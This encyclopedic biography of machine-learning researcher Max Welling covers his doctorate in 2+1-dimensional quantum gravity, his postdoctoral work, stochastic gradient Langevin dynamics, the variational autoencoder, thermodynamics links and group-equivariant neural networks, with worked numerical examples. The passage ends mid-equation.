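# Max Welling: from theoretical physics to machine learning and AI for science

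## Career in outline and the doctorate in quantum gravity

Max Welling, born in 1968, is a Dutch researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a professor at the University of Amsterdam and a co-founder of CuspAI, a company that uses AI to search for new materials. Researchers know him mainly for the variational autoencoder, a method for learning to generate data that he developed with Diederik Kingma, and for neural networks that respect symmetries. He started out as a physicist, with a doctorate in quantum gravity, the attempt to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics.

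Utrecht University's *LIST OF PHD STUDENTS WHO GRADUATED UNDER GERARD t HOOFT'S SUPERVISION* gives the date of the doctorate as 19 January 1998. Underline's *Max Welling*, a speaker's biography from the Qualcomm period, gives the years of the three postdoctoral posts. The University of Amsterdam's appointment notice, *Dr M. Welling professor of Machine Learning* (2013), is the source for the start at Irvine, and its register entry, *prof. dr. M. Welling, 1968*, is the source for the Amsterdam chair.

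| Period | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| to January 1998 | Utrecht University | Doctoral research under Gerard 't Hooft |
| 1998–2000 | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Postdoc with Pietro Perona |
| 2000–2001 | University College London, Gatsby Unit | Postdoc with Geoffrey Hinton |
| 2001–2003 | University of Toronto | Postdoc with Hinton |
| from 2003 | University of California, Irvine | Professor; still held an appointment in January 2013 |
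| from 11 July 2012 | University of Amsterdam | Professor of machine learning; in post in April 2026 |
| 2013–2017 | Scyfer, a university spin-off | Co-founder, until Qualcomm bought the company |
| from 2017 | Qualcomm | Vice president; a past post by 2025 |
| by early 2023 | Microsoft Research | Distinguished scientist, partner and vice president; a past post by 2025 |
| from 2024 | CuspAI | Co-founder; chief technology officer in April 2026 |

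Old biographies of Welling remain online, and they contradict one another. AMLab's *Max Welling*, on the site of the Amsterdam laboratory he heads, still lists him at Microsoft. CERN's undated profile, *Welling, Max*, describes his Microsoft appointment as recent and his Qualcomm one as current, so the two may have overlapped. The latest biography is ICLR's *From Physics to AI to Materials; A Journey from Foundations to Impact* (2026), the notice for a talk he gave at the leading machine learning conference on 23 April 2026. It lists Irvine, Qualcomm and Microsoft as past posts and adds a visiting professorship at Caltech. It also gives his title at CuspAI as chief technology officer, while a 2025 biography from the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting, gives it as chief AI officer (CAIO).

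### Ideas that physics and machine learning share

In an interview for Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, Welling said that "physics is the thread" connecting the different subjects he has worked on. A few concepts account for most of that connection.

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that leave an object or a law unchanged and that one can combine and undo. The quarter turns of a square form a small group. The square looks the same after each turn, two turns combine into a half turn, and three more turns undo the first by bringing every corner back to where it started. The rotations of a sphere form an infinite group.

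Gauge symmetry is the freedom to choose the local frame of description separately at each point without changing the physics. Suppose every town on Earth draws its own reference arrow and records the wind as an angle from that arrow. If one town redraws its arrow, its recorded angle changes even though the wind hasn't. To compare the winds in two towns, somebody has to carry an arrow from one to the other without twisting it. Welling's doctoral work depends on the fact that an arrow carried this way around a closed loop on a curved surface can come back pointing in a new direction.

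In the physics of heat, free energy is a system's average energy minus its temperature times its entropy, where entropy measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the spread with the lowest free energy. For example, suppose a system at temperature 1 has two states, with energies 0 and 1. If it is always in the lower state, its free energy is 0. If it splits its time evenly, its average energy is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69, so its free energy is −0.19. The minimum is about −0.31, which occurs when the system is in the upper state 27 percent of the time.

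Machine learning uses the same quantity to approximate probability distributions, because the one a researcher wants is often too complicated to compute. The researcher substitutes a simpler distribution and calculates its variational free energy, which is the expected energy minus the entropy under that distribution. The variational free energy is never lower than the true free energy and equals it only when the two distributions match, so minimising it improves the approximation.

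A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear step. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A generative model, today usually a neural network, learns the distribution of its data and can produce new samples from it, such as new faces after training on photographs of faces, or new molecules after training on known ones.

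### Gravity with one dimension fewer

Welling's thesis, *Classical and Quantum Gravity in 2+1 Dimensions*, is about gravity in a universe with two dimensions of space and one of time. Andrzej Staruszkiewicz had first studied the subject in 1963, and Welling's supervisor, Gerard 't Hooft, was among the physicists who revived it in 1984. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the year after Welling graduated.

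In our universe, curvature can travel through empty space as gravitational waves, but with one fewer spatial dimension it cannot. Welling (1995) explained why in *Some approaches to 2+1-dimensional gravity coupled to point-particles*, a review based on a summer school lecture in Kazan. The metric, the set of numbers that fixes distances and durations at each point, has six independent components. Three constraint equations remove three of them, and the free choice of coordinates removes the other three, leaving none to make a wave. Without a cosmological constant, which would curve even empty space, such a spacetime is exactly flat wherever there is no matter.

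A particle of mass m at rest still changes the space around it by removing a wedge with an angle of 8πGm, where G is Newton's constant and the units make Gm a pure number. The two edges of the wedge count as the same line, so the space becomes a cone with the particle at its tip.

For Gm = 1/16 the missing angle is 90 degrees. One can build this space by cutting a quarter out of a paper disc and taping the edges together. The paper stays flat everywhere except at the tip, but a circle of radius r around the tip now measures 4.71r instead of 6.28r. Two travellers who set out on parallel lines and pass the particle on opposite sides will meet behind it at a right angle, although no force acts on either of them. An arrow carried once around the tip comes back turned by 90 degrees. The particle's mass has an upper limit at Gm = 1/4, where the missing wedge takes up the full 360 degrees.

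The wedge is wider for a moving particle, because the particle has more energy. Welling's short paper *One-particle Hilbertspace of 2+1 dimensional gravity using non-commuting coordinates* shows that the tangent of half the wedge's angle grows by the factor by which a moving clock slows in relativity. At 60 percent of the speed of light that factor is 1.25, so the 90-degree wedge widens to about 103 degrees.

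Keeping track of many particles is harder. 't Hooft tiled space with flat polygons and tracked how their edges grow, shrink and vanish. Because the tiles are flat, a finite list of numbers describes the universe. 't Hooft used this method to prove that a closed universe of this kind contains no loops in time, since it would collapse before anyone could complete one.

Attempts to quantise gravity in three dimensions of space run into several difficulties at once, and it is hard to tell which of them cause which failures. The flat model does not describe our universe, but it has no gravitons (the quantum particles of gravitational waves) and only finitely many quantities to quantise. It still has problems. The physicist Steven Carlip had shown that different ways of quantising the model do not all lead to the same theory. Welling called this disappointing "in a way", but it was also informative,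 because problems that persist without gravitons must have another cause. Welling suspected the freedom to change coordinates, and the hope was to solve that part of the problem in the flat model, where the mathematics was manageable. In 1995 nobody, to Welling's knowledge, had yet attempted a full quantum field theory of the model.

### A quantum particle at the tip of a cone

't Hooft had taken a first step with a single particle. In ordinary physics, momentum can have any size. 't Hooft noticed that in the flat model it behaves like an angle, which returns to its starting value after a full turn, and he proposed a curved space of possible momenta. The choice of space was open, and he tried both a sphere combined with a circle and a three-dimensional sphere. Welling's short paper lists both, along with two hyperbolic alternatives that Welling was then studying.

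In 1997 Welling and Hans-Jürgen Matschull, also at Utrecht, set out to derive the answer instead of choosing it. In *Quantum Mechanics of a Point Particle in 2+1 Dimensional Gravity*, they start from Einstein's theory and add a term that makes the space immediately around the particle a cone with the right missing angle. The mathematics also requires a second term at the far edge of space, which amounts to an observer at infinity. They then remove the gauge freedom, which is everything that depends only on the choice of local frames. This leaves only the particle's position, as this observer sees it, and its momentum.

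The particle's momentum is the change in an arrow carried once around it. This change is a rotation by the missing angle if the particle is at rest, and a rotation combined with a change of velocity if it is moving. Such transformations form a group, and Matschull and Welling need the version called SL(2), which consists of the two-by-two real matrices with determinant one. Two matrices in SL(2) represent each transformation, which makes it possible to distinguish a particle from an antiparticle. SL(2) is also a curved space, with the same hyperbolic shape as the last of the four candidates in Welling's paper.

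The odd features of the quantum theory all follow from this curvature. In quantum mechanics the position coordinates act as shifts of the momentum. The order of two shifts does not matter on a flat momentum space, but it does on SL(2), just as the result of turning a book about two different axes depends on which turn comes first. The position coordinates therefore do not commute, and no measurement can fix any two of them exactly at once.

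Time becomes discrete for a related reason. The particle's energy is an angle, and in quantum mechanics the quantity paired with an angle comes in whole steps, as angular momentum does in atoms. In this model that quantity is time, and its step is the Planck length, 4πGħ, where ħ is Planck's constant and the speed of light is one.

The usual wave equation for a relativistic particle, the Klein–Gordon equation, turns into a rule that steps from one tick to the next:

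ψ(t+1) + ψ(t−1) = 2 (cos μ / cosh χ) ψ(t)

Here ψ is the wave function, μ stands for 4πGm, and χ measures how fast the particle moves. When the particle with Gm = 1/16 is at rest, μ is 45 degrees and χ is zero, so the factor on the right is √2. A wave whose first two values are 1 and 0.71 continues with 0, −0.71 and −1, and repeats every eight ticks. When the Planck length shrinks to zero, the equation reduces to the ordinary one, as it should.

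Space is only partly discrete. Distances vary continuously at points that a light signal from the origin could not reach, but at points that a slower-than-light signal could reach, the particle sits on rings with particular radii. The smallest ring has a radius of four Planck lengths eight ticks after the origin, and it grows with the square root of the time. No state puts the particle at a single point or closer to the origin than one Planck length.

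The theory singles out one point of spacetime, the origin, which ordinary physics never does, and it gives spacetime a built-in handedness. Matschull and Welling reported both problems and suggested a solution. With several particles, the coordinates would describe the distance between two of them, and the special point would be the place where they meet. The minimum distance would then mean that two particles can never come closer than one Planck length. They had made some progress on this but had no full theory of many particles. Their result is a solid derivation for one particle in a universe with one dimension fewer than ours, and it is at best suggestive about real spacetime.

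Welling was already leaving the field. The April 1998 version of the paper lists Utrecht as both authors' institution, but gives Welling an e-mail address in Caltech's computer vision group. He later told Latent Space that with this kind of quantum gravity you are "pretty much guaranteed there's going to be no impact", beyond perhaps a few papers. He said that when he was younger he simply followed whatever excited him, and that the wish to be useful came later, with worry about climate change. He still admires 't Hooft, whom he called the most brilliant man he had ever met, and still follows his attempts to rebuild quantum mechanics on more understandable foundations.

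### Institutions and honours

Much of Welling's influence on machine learning has come through organising the field. He was program chair of NeurIPS, its largest conference, in 2013, responsible for selecting papers, and general chair in 2014. He joined the board of the conference's foundation in 2015. From 2011 to 2015 he was also associate editor in chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading computer vision journal. He became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together scientists from many countries for long-running programmes. CIFAR's *Max Welling* lists him in the Learning in Machines & Brains programme.

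His main European project was ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. It began with an open letter of 24 April 2018, in which leading European researchers complained that Europe was "not keeping up". According to ELLIS (2018), many of the best laboratories and doctoral places were in North America, and investment there and in China was far larger. The researchers proposed a laboratory spread over many countries and good enough to keep talent in Europe. On 6 December 2018, in Montreal, they founded a society to build it, and the announcement by ELLIS (2018) names Welling among the founders. The plans included a research network and a doctoral programme across Europe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) launched* (2018). Welling sat on the founding board until 2021. The network has since grown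 to two institutes and 41 units in 17 countries, by ELLIS's own count, but it is harder to measure whether it has narrowed the gap described in the letter.

Welling co-founded the Innovation Centre for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch national organisation in which universities run research laboratories with companies and public bodies.

Apart from prizes for particular papers, Welling's honours came late in his career and close together. In May 2025 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him for life as one of 17 new members, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Max Welling appointed member of the KNAW* (2025). At a summit in Copenhagen in 2025, the ELIAS Alliance, a European group that encourages scientists to start companies, gave him its first Sciencepreneurship Award, partly for CuspAI, according to ELLIS. The 2026 conference biography can be read as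 dating this award to 2026 instead. He received the Dutch AI Award on 4 March 2026. The University of Amsterdam reported that the jury judged that nobody in the Netherlands had contributed more to the country's AI ecosystem, and that it cited his publications and his part in setting up ELLIS.

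## Learning probability models: from postdoctoral work to the variational autoencoder

### Learning to recognise faces and cars

At Caltech, Welling worked with Pietro Perona on how a program could learn to recognise faces or cars from cluttered photographs. Most systems of the time needed a person to mark the eyes and noses by hand, or to photograph every object against a plain background. In *Unsupervised Learning of Models for Recognition* (2000), Weber, Welling and Perona presented a program that needed neither hand-marked features nor plain backgrounds.

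The program first finds about 150 distinctive points in each photograph, such as corners and the centres of circles. It cuts out an 11-by-11-pixel patch around each point and groups similar patches. Features such as eyes recur across photographs more than background patches do, so the large groups tend to come from the object. This step produced 81 candidate parts for faces and 80 for cars. A model then describes the object as a "constellation" of two to five parts, with a probability distribution over their relative positions.

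The program has to infer which patches in a given photograph belong to the face and which to the clutter. That assignment is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity assumed to lie behind the data. The standard tool for such problems is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between calculating how probable each assignment is under the current model and refitting the model using those probabilities as weights. An outer search around this loop swaps parts in and out and keeps a swap if the model classifies better.

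With four parts, the models correctly classified 93.5 percent of the test images for faces and 86.5 percent for cars. The choice of parts was surprising. The face models relied on eye corners and the hairline and almost never on the nose. The car models concentrated on the dark shadow under the car until the researchers filtered the images.

The learning was not fully "unsupervised", since the photographs were labeled by whether they contained the object. The program could handle objects anywhere in the picture, but not rotated or rescaled ones. Perona and other colleagues dealt with scale in a 2003 paper, which also won a ten-year prize, according to Pourbahrami in *Professor Perona Receives Longuet-Higgins Prize*.

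The paper from 2000 won the Koenderink Prize in 2010, according to UC Irvine's *Center Member wins Koenderink Prize at European Conference on Computer Vision*. The prize recognizes lasting work from the same conference ten years earlier. Two papers won that year, and Fleet, who wrote *Koenderink Prize, ECCV 2010*, was an author of the other one.

### Boltzmann machines with Hinton

In London and then Toronto, Welling worked with Geoffrey Hinton on models whose form comes directly from physics. A Boltzmann machine assigns an energy E(x) to every configuration x of its units, and the probability of x is exp(−E(x))/Z. Configurations with lower energy are more probable, as in a physical system at a fixed temperature. Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With 100 units that can each be on or off, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

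Training such a model lowers the energy of the real data and raises the energy of configurations that the model produces. The second part is hard because drawing a fair sample from the model can take a very long simulation. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts the simulation at a real data point and stops after a few steps. The gradient is slightly wrong but often good enough. In 2002 Welling and Hinton applied this method to a simplified version of the Boltzmann machine.

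Welling's two best-known papers on probability models both deal with distributions that are easy to write down but require too much computation to work with. The first, from his years at Irvine, uses random simulation, and the second, from Amsterdam, uses a trained approximation.

### Adding noise to training

Ordinary training ends with one setting of a model's weights. A Bayesian method estimates the posterior, the distribution over all settings given the data, which also shows how uncertain each weight is. In 2011 the usual ways of sampling from a posterior had to go through the whole dataset at every step, so researchers with large datasets mostly gave up on them. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, solved this problem by adding one term to the ordinary training rule. Yee Whye Teh was at the Gatsby Unit, where Welling had worked with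 Hinton a decade earlier.

Suppose there are N data points. The algorithm draws a small batch of n points and computes the gradient, the direction in which the weights θ should move to make the batch more probable. It multiplies this by N/n, so that the batch stands in for the whole dataset, and adds the gradient of the prior, which encodes what one believed about θ beforehand. It takes a step of size h in that direction. Finally it adds random noise η, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is also h:

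Δθ = (h/2) [∇ log p(θ) + (N/n) Σ ∇ log p(xᵢ|θ)] + η

For example, let θ be the unknown mean of 1,000 measurements that scatter around it with variance 1, and let the prior be a normal distribution around 0, also with variance 1. The current guess is 0.5, and a batch of ten measurements averages 0.7. The batch gradient is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which scales up to 200 for all 1,000 measurements, and the prior contributes −0.5. With h = 0.0001, the gradient moves θ up by 0.010, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise drawn is −0.006, the new θ is 0.504.

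The noise has to match the step size so that it balances the pull of the gradient. For a bell-shaped posterior with variance v, each gradient step shrinks the distance between θ and the centre by a fraction h/2v, which for small steps reduces the variance of θ by a fraction h/v. The noise adds h to the variance. The two effects cancel when the variance of θ equals v, so θ wanders over the posterior with the right spread instead of settling at its peak. Physicists call this motion Langevin dynamics, after the equation for a particle pulled by a force and knocked about by molecules.

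The random choice of batch is a second source of noise and, unlike the added noise, is not matched to anything. Its variance shrinks in proportion to h², while the variance of the added noise shrinks only in proportion to h. In the example, the batch noise has 2.5 times the variance of the added noise at h = 0.0001, but only one fortieth of it at h = 0.000001. The algorithm therefore changes automatically from ordinary training into sampling as the steps get smaller.

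Welling and Teh tested this on several problems. On a dataset of 32,561 records with 123 features each, prediction accuracy levelled off before the algorithm had gone through the data once. On recordings of magnetic fields from the brain, it produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while a standard sampler that used all the data needed 9,000 seconds for 100,000. The two distributions looked very similar. However, the sample counts overstate the new method's advantage, because its steps were at least ten times smaller and samples so close together carry little new information.

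The method's simplicity has other drawbacks too. The steps have to shrink towards zero, so exploration keeps slowing down. Crossing the whole posterior still takes about as many steps as one pass through the data, and Welling and Teh wrote that the method was "not a silver bullet". They gave an intuitive argument for convergence and left a solid proof to later work.

Chen and colleagues (2014) soon extended it in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* by adding momentum, so that θ could travel further between samples. They found that the obvious way of adding momentum could go arbitrarily wrong, so they included a friction term to counteract the batch noise. In *Distributed Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, Ahn, Shahbaba and Welling spread the sampling over many machines, each working mostly on its own share of the data.

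The 2011 paper won the Test of Time Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. The entry in ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2021) lists only Welling's name, but the Talking Machines podcast episode *ICML 2021* (2021) identifies the paper.

### The variational autoencoder

Diederik Kingma was Welling's doctoral student in Amsterdam from 2013 to 2017, and says he also joined OpenAI's founding team during that time. In December 2013, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) described a way to train generative models with latent variables that works with neural networks and large datasets.

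To produce an image, the model first draws a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, from a standard normal distribution. A neural network, the decoder, then turns z into a distribution over images x. After successful training on handwritten digits, nearby values of z give similar digits.

The model is hard to train. Calculating the probability it assigns to a given image requires averaging over every possible z, and almost all values of z lead to images that look nothing like the given one. A sampler could search for suitable values instead, but this would require a separate simulation for every image.

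Kingma and Welling added a second network, the encoder, which looks at an image and proposes where its z might lie. For each latent variable it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a normal distribution q(z|x). The same encoder serves all images, so a new one needs only a single pass through the network. Both networks train together on one objective, the evidence lower bound:

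log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is taken over values of z drawn from the encoder, so the first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image well from them. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It penalises the encoder for straying from the standard normal p(z). Without it, the encoder could map each image to its own remote region, and a z drawn from p(z) would then decode to a meaningless image. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior of z, so raising the bound can improve the model and the encoder at once.

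One obstacle remains. Training needs to know how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result, but a random draw lies between these numbers and the decoder. The general-purpose estimate of that gradient is so noisy that it is useless in practice. Kingma and Welling instead draw a number ε from a standard normal distribution, which does not depend on the networks at all, and compute

z = μ + σε

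Now z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, and gradients pass through it. This is the reparameterisation trick.

Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for an image with one latent variable, and the random draw is ε = 0.4. Then z = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. The divergence from the standard normal has an exact formula, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which here gives ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82. Raising μ raises z by the same amount, and raising σ raises z by 0.4 times as much. If the decoder's score improves at a rate of 2 as z grows, the rebuilding term pushes μ up with strength 2 and σ up with strength 0.8. The divergence pushes μ down towards 0 with strength 1 and σ up towards 1 with strength 1.5. Overall, the training step increases both.

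The experiments were small by present standards. Kingma and Welling trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Frey Face, a smaller set of pictures of one man's face. Each network had a single hidden layer, with 500 units for the digits and 200 for the faces. One draw of ε per image was enough with batches of 100. They mainly compared their method with the wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton and others had published in 1995. Wake-sleep also trains an encoder and a decoder, but on two separate objectives that together do not amount to a bound on the probability of the data. The new method learned faster and reached a better bound in every experiment, and superfluous latent variables did not cause overfitting. Wake-sleep's one advantage was that it can handle discrete latent variables, while the reparameterisation trick needs continuous ones.

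Kingma and Welling credited Tim Salimans and David Knowles with a similar reparameterisation in earlier work, and noted that Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra had independently developed much the same method. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its first Test of Time award to Kingma and Welling's paper in 2024. ICLR (2024) credited it with having "spearheaded the integration of deep learning with scalable probabilistic inference".

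### Blurred pictures and later uses

Variational autoencoders became known for blurred images. The divergence term penalises the information that z carries, so the encoder tends to drop fine detail, and the decoder has to predict it without that information. If a pixel could equally well be black or white, a decoder that minimises squared error does best by predicting grey, and uncertain edges and strands of hair blur in the same way. The bound can also be loose, and it is hard to check by how much. Kingma and Welling could estimate the true probability of the data only for models with three latent variables, because their estimates became unreliable in higher dimensions.

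Researchers nevertheless found many uses for the method. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), Kingma and Welling cite applications to voice conversion and controllable text generation. Today the method is most visible as a component of image and video generators. These mostly use diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noise into data in many small steps. Running a diffusion model on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so many systems compress the pictures with an autoencoder, run the diffusion model on the compressed version, and decode the result. In Wan 2.1, a video generator that Alibaba released in 2025, the autoencoder replaces a block of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames, or 768 colour values, with 16 numbers.

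The autoencoder has a narrower role there than in 2013. Developers typically give the divergence penalty very little weight and add training objectives that penalize blur. New compressed images then come from the diffusion model instead of the standard normal distribution.

### Free energy and the 2026 book

The evidence lower bound is the negative of a variational free energy, a quantity from physics. The energy of z here is −log p(x|z) − log p(z), which is low when z is plausible and explains the image well. A physical system with this energy at temperature 1 would settle into the true posterior of z, and its free energy would be −log p(x). The negative lower bound is a variational free energy because it equals the expected energy under the encoder's distribution minus that distribution's entropy. In the example with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the energy term from the standard normal, −log p(z),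 averages 1.544 and the entropy is 0.726, so the difference matches the 0.82 found above.

Machine learning researchers have known this for a long time. Welling told Latent Space that Hinton and Radford Neal had written down the variational free energy decades earlier. Welling's lecture slides, *Free Energy is All You Need*, extend the comparison to the EM algorithm of the Caltech paper. Refitting the model corresponds to work because it changes the energies themselves, as pushing a piston does to a gas. Updating the probabilities of the latent variables moves the system between states of fixed energy, and the resulting energy change corresponds to heat.

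Welling's latest book, *Generative AI and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (Welling, Lu and Holdijk, 2026), takes this much further. It connects generative models with stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and entropy in small, fluctuating systems away from equilibrium. The 307-page book grew out of lectures at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. It begins with the necessary mathematics and physics, spends most of its length on processes that move in discrete steps, and finishes with continuous time. Cambridge University Press' *Statistical physics, network science and complex systems* lists it as published in August 2026. In an endorsement, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who led the 2015 work that introduced diffusion models, called it "the most interesting textbook I have read this year".

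Welling told Latent Space that the mathematics of the two fields is "actually identical". The abstract for a talk on the same subject in Caltech's *Physics Colloquium* uses the weaker word "analogy". The stronger word is defensible for the mathematics, because a theorem about chains of random steps holds whether the chains describe molecules or pixels. The Crooks fluctuation theorem, a central result of stochastic thermodynamics, compares a process with its reversal. If a process uses 2 units more work than the change in free energy requires, at temperature 1, its path is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the same path in the reverse process. Averaged over all paths, the logarithm of this ratio is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence can never be negative, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Training a diffusion model minimises the same kind of divergence,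 between a chain of steps that adds noise to data and a chain that removes it.

The physical meaning does not transfer as easily. Any distribution without zero probabilities can be written as exp(−E), so we can't infer anything about the world from the fact that a model has an energy. Welling's slides state that faster generation dissipates more work, but the "work" in the formula measures statistical mismatch, not heat from the chip. On an ordinary computer, a diffusion model that generates an image in fewer steps usually uses less electricity, because it runs the network fewer times.

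A better test is whether one field can use the other's results, and some evidence suggests that it can. LPENS's *Dynamical regimes of diffusion models* describes work by physicists at the École normale supérieure in Paris, who used statistical physics to analyse how diffusion models turn noise into images. They identified a moment, similar to a phase transition, at which the class of object in an emerging image becomes fixed. Du (2025), in *Bridging Non-equilibrium Simulation and Probabilistic Machine Learning*, described how machine learning speeds up the estimation of free energies in chemistry and how thermodynamics helps to control diffusion models.

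*Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) proposes a machine in which the two meanings of heat would coincide. The natural random motion of a physical system, which follows Langevin dynamics, would itself turn noise into data. Training makes the system likely to retrace the noising process backwards, which also keeps down the heat it gives off. So far Whitelam has demonstrated the idea in a digital simulation, where the heat is only a calculated quantity.

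## Building symmetry into neural networks: Amsterdam, Scyfer and Qualcomm

### The Amsterdam lab and two companies

When the University of Amsterdam announced Welling's appointment in January 2013, it said he wanted to scale up statistical methods to very large models and datasets, and to find out what neuroscience and cognitive science could offer machine learning. The research plans it listed did not include symmetry. That work began with a practical problem that interested Taco Cohen, then a graduate student. Neural networks needed thousands or millions of training examples, but there are few good ones for something like lung tumours, as Quanta Magazine's *An Idea From Physics Helps AI See in Higher Dimensions* explains. Welling told Latent Space that Cohen was "the main driver" of this research.

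Welling used to direct the Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab (AMLab), which also works on probability models such as the variational autoencoder. Jan-Willem van de Meent now directs it, and Welling is one of its six faculty members, according to AMLab. The lab takes part in joint laboratories with the American phone-chip maker Qualcomm and the engineering company Bosch.

In 2013 Welling, Cohen and Jörgen Sandig founded Scyfer, which sold custom machine learning. Its clients included the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, the bank ABN Amro and the telephone company KPN, according to Amsterdam Smart City's *Scyfer B.V.* For Tata Steel it built a system that looked for surface defects in camera images. StartupJuncture reported that the system could check a two-kilometre coil of steel to the nearest square millimetre.

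Qualcomm announced on 16 August 2017 that it was buying Scyfer for an undisclosed price. StartupJuncture called the deal an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly for the staff, which fits Qualcomm's (2017) description of adding "a talented team". The team would stay in Amsterdam, and Welling kept his university chair. Qualcomm already had ties to the university through QUVA, a joint laboratory they had set up in 2015.

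As a Qualcomm vice president, Welling worked on making neural networks small enough for phones. In Qualcomm's *How algorithmic advances make power-efficient AI possible* (2018), he predicted that people would soon judge AI by the intelligence it delivers per joule of energy. One way to save energy is to add noise to the weights during training and then remove the parts of the network that contribute little. Welling reported that this Bayesian method compressed an image classifier about threefold while keeping nearly the same accuracy.

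Another way is to store each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so weights must be rounded, and rounding each one to the nearest value is not always best. Suppose a unit adds up two inputs of 1, each with a weight of 0.4, and only whole numbers are available. The correct sum is 0.8. Rounding both weights to the nearest whole number gives 0, while rounding one of them up gives 1, which is closer. Qualcomm's *Pushing the boundaries of AI research* (2020), also by Welling, describes a method called AdaRound that searches for good rounding choices and loses little accuracy at four bits.

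In the 2018 article, Welling also noted that an image network that recognises a dog may fail when the dog is upside down, a weakness that compression does not fix.

### One filter in four orientations

Convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, search a picture with small filters. A 3×3 filter is a grid of nine weights. The network lays it over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. It repeats this at every position, and the sums form a new picture, called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the network uses the same nine weights at every position, shifting the picture shifts the feature map. This is an example of equivariance, which means that transforming a network's input transforms its output in a corresponding way.

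Ordinary filters do not have this property for rotations. For example, a filter that responds to edges with the bright side on the right stops responding if the picture is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, because the bright side is then at the top. The network has to learn another filter for the rotated edge from examples that contain it.

In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) applied every filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, so that a filter with nine weights produces four feature maps. In the example, the first map marks edges that are bright on the right, and the others mark edges that are bright at the top, on the left and at the bottom. When the picture makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, the contents of each map turn with it and move to the next map, with those of the fourth moving to the first.

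The next layer receives four maps per filter instead of one, so each of its filters needs 36 weights, in a grid of nine for each map. To rotate one of these filters by a quarter turn, the network rotates all four grids and shifts each to the next place in the order, with the last moving to first. After the last of these layers, the network keeps only the largest of the four values at each position, so rotating the image by a quarter turn doesn't change the answer.

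For a fair comparison, Cohen and Welling reduced the number of filters per layer from 20 to 10. A typical layer then has 10 × 10 × 36 = 3,600 weights, the same number as the ordinary layer (20 × 20 × 9). The method saves weights and training examples but not computation, because ten filters in four orientations produce 40 maps, and the layer does about four times as much arithmetic as the ordinary one.

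The main test used 62,000 handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle, with 10,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 5.03 percent of the test digits, compared with 3.98 percent for the best earlier method and 2.28 percent for the network with four orientations. When Cohen and Welling discarded the orientation after every layer, the error was 3.21 percent. A 7 consists of two strokes at a certain angle to each other, and later layers cannot detect that angle if the direction of each stroke has been discarded.

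Quarter turns only roughly match digits rotated by any angle. In *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019), which used better networks overall, an ordinary network had an error of 2.87 percent, compared with 1.02 percent for a network with four orientations and 0.80 percent for one with twelve. Increasing the number to 20 did not reduce the error further. These networks are still only approximately equivariant for angles between their orientations. The one in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025), for example, has eight orientations and is exactly equivariant only for multiples of 45 degrees.

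Cohen originally aimed to reduce the amount of data networks need, and the best evidence that his method does this comes from medicine. In 2018 Cohen and Marysia Winkels extended the method to three-dimensional CT scans. According to Quanta Magazine, their network could detect signs of lung cancer after training on a tenth of the data that other networks used.

### Spheres and curved surfaces

On a sphere, it is not clear what it means to keep a filter upright. A filter that slides from a point on the equator to the opposite point on the globe arrives upright if it travels along the equator, but upside down if it travels over the north pole.

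Physicists deal with this using gauge symmetry. Cohen, Weiler and colleagues (2019) used the same idea in *Gauge Equivariant Convolutional Networks and the Icosahedral CNN*. They choose an arbitrary reference direction at every point and ensure that the choice does not affect the result. Cohen developed the theory with Maurice Weiler, another of Welling's doctoral students, and Welling and Berkay Kicanaoglu were co-authors of the paper.

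The easy solution is to use only filters that look the same from every direction, but these cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one. Cohen and colleagues instead apply each filter in six orientations, 60 degrees apart, so every point carries six numbers. If the reference direction at a point turns by 60 degrees, the numbers (a, b, c, d, e, f) become (f, a, b, c, d, e), or the reverse if it turns the other way. The underlying pattern is unchanged. The filters of the next layer must respect this, which gives the condition

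K(g⁻¹v) = ρ′(g⁻¹) K(v) ρ(g)

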